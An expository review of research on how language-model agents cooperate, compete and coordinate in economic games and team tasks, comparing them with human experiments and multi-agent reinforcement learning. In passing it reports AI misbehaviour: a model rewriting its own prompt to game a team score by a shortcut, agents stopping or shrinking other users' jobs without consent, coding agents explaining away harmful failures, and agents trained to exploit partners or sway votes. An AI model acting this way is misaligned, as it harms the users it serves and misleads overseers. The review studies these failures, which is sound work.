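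The moral version's utility function doesn't explain its low prices. A seller that asks which price would earn it the most if both sellers charged it should choose the monopoly price. The model may have learned from the examples that it was a moral character and then charged customers less because people usually consider that moral. If so, text written by people still shaped how the training carried over to a new situation.

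*Social Priors* (2026) examined whether a trained disposition persists after a model sees evidence about a particular partner. In a trust game, after ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid them, models given antisocial training sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to the user of an AI assistant. Models given prosocial training sent about $8.60 to both. A history of repayment reduced the effect of training but did not remove it for every kind of partner.

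Instructions can have large effects even when the model doesn't change. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a series of games, starting with short prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' next prompts. In the last game, ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment, these groups earned 27.4 percent less than groups that had played no earlier games. In their written reasoning, the models given lessons often treated betrayal as inevitable.

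Agents that played the same series of games with bland lessons, such as advice to consider the options carefully, earned more than agents that had played no earlier games. The lessons therefore caused the damage, not the experience of playing. This makes the study poor evidence about reward training, which involves no written lessons.

Madmoun and Lahlou also let players send a single word before a Stag Hunt, a game in which hunting together pays best but hunting alone fails. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0 to 48.3 percent. In the public goods game with the usual return, a message raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered average earnings by almost a third, apparently because other agents exploited and punished those who signalled cooperation.

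Talk therefore changed the behaviour of models untrained on these games, as it changes people's. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split could send any message but still took all the coins. The comparison is imperfect, because even a selfish player wants to coordinate in a Stag Hunt. A better test would have the same model play Trust-and-Split with and without messages, before and after reward training.

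### Rewards for mathematics and code

Most reward training uses tasks other than social dilemmas, but it could still change how a model treats a partner. In COOPSHIFT, Liu and colleagues followed one model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training stages. The table shows its average cooperation in five social dilemmas.

| After training on | Single decision | 200 rounds, last 40 visible |
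|---|---|---|
| Text only (base model) | 55% | 46% |
| Example answers | 40% | 45% |
| Human preferences | 56% | 39% |
| Following instructions | 67% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 54% |
| Programming | 61% | 53% |
| Software repair | 62% | 52% |

The last three stages reward correct or useful technical work, and together they hardly changed cooperation in repeated play. Training the model to follow instructions raised cooperation by 15 percentage points.

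DeepSeekMath shows the opposite. Averaged over the payoff settings, GRPO training on mathematics lowered its contributions in the repeated public goods game from 36 to 4 percent. Its restraint in using a shared resource fell from 59 to 22 percent. Neither result came from training on a social dilemma, so developers can't assume that rewarding a model for solitary work leaves its social behaviour unchanged.

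The trained DeepSeekMath model didn't learn to play rationally either. In one game, all three players receive a benefit if at least one volunteers to pay for it. When volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, the model volunteered only 16.5 percent of the time. In a single round, rational players who all use the same strategy would volunteer about 65 percent of the time, because if they volunteered less, all three would miss the benefit too often.

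When training involves other players, what the reward measures also matters. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained agents on games such as Avalon, where some players have secret roles. The agents became good at inferring roles and predicting others' decisions. In controlled tasks, they learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured this influence.

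### When to change the reference class

These results suggest that human experiments are the better guide to agents that inherited their social behaviour from text, while multi-agent reinforcement learning is the better guide to agents that a developer has optimized on the interaction itself. The greedy models of Piche and colleagues support the second claim, at least for training against copies. DeepSeekMath fits neither category because its developers optimized it heavily, but never on a game.

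Language models seem to need little optimization to change how they play. Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 steps of 64 games, or roughly 32,000 rounds, while Calvano's pricing learners took 850,000 periods to settle. A full run on the prisoner's dilemma took about six hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A language model can already interpret the rules, so the reward only has to change which moves it chooses.

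Besides the number of steps, the result depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is part of the formula for preference training. Greed with a losing hand gains 5 points, which Piche and colleagues scaled to 0.05, and their penalty was 0.001. By that formula, the odds of greed rise by a factor of exp(0.05 / 0.001), or e⁵⁰, which would outweigh almost any earlier habit. With a penalty of 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.7, and an agent that used to hold back 90 percent of the time would still do so 77 percent of the time.

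Commercial training probably doesn't use this kind of optimization on most general assistants. Piche and colleagues describe current agents as trained from a single-agent perspective, and none of Nemotron-Cascade's published training stages rewards a model for beating a partner. The wide differences Affonso found between developers also suggest that commercial training doesn't push all models towards defection. But developers publish little about how they train their most advanced models, so outsiders can't rule out this kind of optimization.

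Greedy agents are more likely to come from a company that fine-tunes a purchasing agent by rewarding it for the money it saves. If the agent negotiates during training mostly with copies of itself or with models that never change, the evidence points to greed or exploitation. If it deals with many kinds of partner that also learn, work by Weis and colleagues suggests it might learn to cooperate. A forecaster therefore needs to know which partners the agent trained with as well as what it was rewarded for.

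## Teams of agents on realistic work

A language agent that handles purchasing will rarely have to choose between two labelled moves with a table of payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that experiments with such toy games can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave. More realistic scenarios create a different problem, because a group may fail at a complicated task through poor reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

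The foundation instead proposes measuring the properties of individual agents: their basic motives (such as altruism or spite), models of other agents, communication and commitments, handling of norms, and strategic skill. Researchers would find out how each property affects groups, then test how strongly a particular agent has it. They would use simulations to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

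This approach is harder to apply if an agent's properties depend on the group it works in, which the foundation accepts can happen. For example, an agent that always tests its work when alone may stop testing when it works with eight others.

### Responsibility in a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of change in Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that can be fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program with no false alarms would have to treat 27 patients to catch 95 percent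 of cases, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient.

A single agent gave more weight to safety than a team of a project manager and eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Neither a model's capability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would do on another.

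Teams ran the finished sepsis program on real data less often than single agents, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to explain it away or treat it as someone else's problem. On average across the models, a single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than a team's. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found a harmful result and tried to fix it. They may have overestimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

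Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. In *Group influences on the helpfulness of accident witnesses*, Darley and Latané found that people who overheard someone having a seizure were less likely to report it when more potential helpers were present. A simpler explanation for the coders' inaction would be that the manager had assigned each of them one module, and models learn to stay within their instructions. But telling every coder to fix any safety problem, in any module, did not close the gap in the sepsis task. Giving that authority to a single coder, the safety lead, worked well for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

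Naming a leader helps human groups too. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) staged a choking fit during a group task. Participants assigned to lead the group were likely to help, while subordinates generally did not. Familiarity with the surroundings and a cohesive group also make bystanders more likely to act, according to *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*.

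The causes may still differ between people and agents. Human bystanders sometimes report that they did not expect anyone else to help, so diffusion of responsibility can't explain every case (*Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, 2026). Reluctance to act in front of an audience also fits much of the human data, but it is a less likely explanation for the coders, who had no direct contact with each other in the basic team.

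So human evidence anticipated both the problem and the remedy, but it came from social psychology, not from economic games. Game theory also predicts that individuals do less in larger groups. Take the game that DeepSeekMath played, in which one volunteer is enough and volunteering costs an eighth of the benefit. If n rational players all use the same strategy, each volunteers with probability p, where

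(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 1/8.

This gives each player a 65 percent chance of volunteering in a group of three and a 23 percent chance in a group of nine, while the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 4 to 10 percent. But these players hold back to avoid a cost, whereas the coders had no private payoff to protect. Deep MARL doesn't clearly predict this case. Agents trained with a reward for catching sepsis would probably have learned to test the program.

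### One agent per user

Unlike the coders, who shared a goal, the users in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) competed for a limited resource, each through a separate agent. The four settings were a budget of computing tokens shared by researchers, a queue for merging code, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. In one example of the first setting, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request.

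| Result | Coordinator | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Merge queue, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The first four rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic rows give the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs altogether. In the group orders, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

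Economists would expect a coordinator to do better, because it is like the sole owner of a lake. They would be less likely to predict how the teams failed. Agents in GovSim ruined their lake by taking too much, but many agents with a computing budget never acted. With four users, 66 percent of Sonnet 5's agents acted, or between two and three per team. With sixteen users, 10 percent acted, or between one and two per team. The scenarios differed between team sizes, which may explain some of the drop. Teams also wasted tokens on jobs they never finished.

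GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value. This loosely resembles Perolat's result, in which reinforcement learners kept removing one another from the game and this let the apples regrow.

Communication had mixed effects. Opus 5's teams achieved 30 percent of the possible value from the computing budget with messages, but only 7 percent without them. In the clinic, however, teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without direct messages and 70 percent in matching runs with them, though the teams without direct messages could still read shared patient notes. People in laboratory experiments generally manage a common resource better when they can talk, so someone relying on those experiments would not have expected the clinic result.

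The remedies also varied. In the computing task, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. Firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised the success rate of Opus 5's clinic teams from 71 to 95 percent. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before a colleague's message had reached it. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages turned 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46 percent when the runs were simply repeated. Neither economic experiments nor deep MARL would have drawn attention to the problem of unread messages.

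### Paying to protect someone else

Agents may also neglect a check because they bear its cost while others get the benefit. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem, called moral hazard in teams, in 1982. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned it into a text game. An agent can answer a question of its own for 0.35 points, or pay a fee k to find out which option in its partner's case is dangerous. In the controlled version, a scripted partner makes sure that finding out earns the pair 1 point, of which the agent receives a share α. Checking is then in the agent's own interest only if

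α > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.20, checking costs a total of 0.55 and gains the pair 1 point. An agent that gets half of that point therefore loses 0.05 by checking.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra followed this boundary closely. They never checked when checking would lose them 0.05 points, and almost always checked when it would gain them 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the boundary, but it still checked in 46 percent of all cases where it would lose points itself by checking. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98 percent of such cases. Both Claude models understood the payoffs, and they sometimes put the partner's safety first in their written reasons.

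Holmström's theory therefore predicted roughly where three of the five models tested would switch. Economic experiments suggest a mixture of selfish and other-regarding players, which fits the models as a group but doesn't identify which models are selfish. A model also doesn't stay in one category. When Malenfant let two copies of Fable 5 play the whole game, with no scripted partner, they checked only 27 percent of the time and never succeeded as a team.

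Malenfant also had models rewrite their own instructions to raise their scores. The success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its rate of checking fell from 51 percent to almost zero. It had learned that the dangerous option always had the highest visible value. Its success rate fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke that link and to zero when he reversed it. This training changed only the prompt, but experience with reward-trained agents would suggest the same result. Optimizing for the team's score taught the model a shortcut instead of the cooperative behaviour the score was meant to encourage.

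### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also fail as a group even when each has good information and a clear reward. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) compares people, language models and simple learners in the same game, in which commuters choose between two roads each day. A road used by n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so if they split evenly, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes.

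| Daily message | People | GPT-5.4 mini | Simple learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 96 min | Near balance |
| Yesterday's travel times | 62 min | 71 min | At least 91 min |
| Yesterday's emptier road, with a warning that others may switch to it | 62 min | 95 min | Cannot read the warning |

The 91-minute figure is a lower bound calculated from how unevenly the learners split. People played in groups of 20 and the others in groups of 50, but GPT agents did about as badly in groups of 20 as in groups of 50.

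After the warning, about 96 percent of the GPT agents crowded onto one road and stayed there. When 47 agents took one road and 3 took the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 to 26 minutes by switching. Each apparently predicted that the others would switch. Letting the model reason reduced the crowding, but agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning.

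People may have avoided this because they differed from each other, with some consistently taking the recommended road and others consistently avoiding it, although the experiment did not test that explanation. In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so anyone who had delegated the commute to an agent would have lost time.

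*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, published by the same researchers in November 2026, found a similar loss of capacity. Nine agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, and all nine agents learned that A had just recovered from a failure. For four of the five models, nearly all the copies chose A, leaving B idle, and they completed about six jobs when eight were possible. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed 4.9. If each agent had chosen A with 74 percent probability, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

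Giving each agent a different random number, without explaining its purpose, raised completions to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but giving the whole group the same number did not. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A in every condition.

Human experiments and reinforcement learning both suggest that the agents should have spread out better. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites work by Rapoport and colleagues in which the number of people entering a market settled near its capacity, although individuals remained unpredictable. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), a study by Whitehead predicts that reinforcement learners choosing whether to visit a crowded bar will sort themselves into regulars and those that stay away. They can divide this way because their experiences gradually make them different. The nine server agents had identical histories, which made the test unusually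 hard, but the GPT commuters had different histories and still made the same choice.

The problem also appears outside traffic and servers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people and pairs of copies of the same model to name something, such as a city. When pairs were rewarded for matching, the copies matched 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent. When they were rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27 percent of the time and people only 4 percent. A forecast based on human data would therefore underestimate how often copies agree in both cases.

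### Unfamiliar partners

Agents from different developers may have the opposite difficulty, because they have to cooperate with partners unlike themselves. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a contest that tested this. Twenty-five teams wrote programs to guide the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, through scenarios told in ordinary language, such as workers deciding whether to strike or two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. The contestants did not know the final scenarios or partners in advance. Their agents were sometimes the majority in a group and sometimes the minority.

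The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five clearly beat a simple agent designed to act rationally. Before the contest, the organizers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it required, much as the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the rational one mainly in their skill at persuasion.

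People in public goods experiments punish free riders even at a cost to themselves, so a forecast based on human data would have overestimated these agents' ability to enforce norms. But the scale is not based on human scores, and Gemma 2 9B is now a very weak model. The organizers modelled the contest on Melting Pot, an earlier contest for reinforcement learners. Several contestants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so they may have tuned their agents to their practice partners. This is a familiar weakness of reinforcement learners. Werner's pricing learners, for example, colluded with copies of themselves but did much worse with people.
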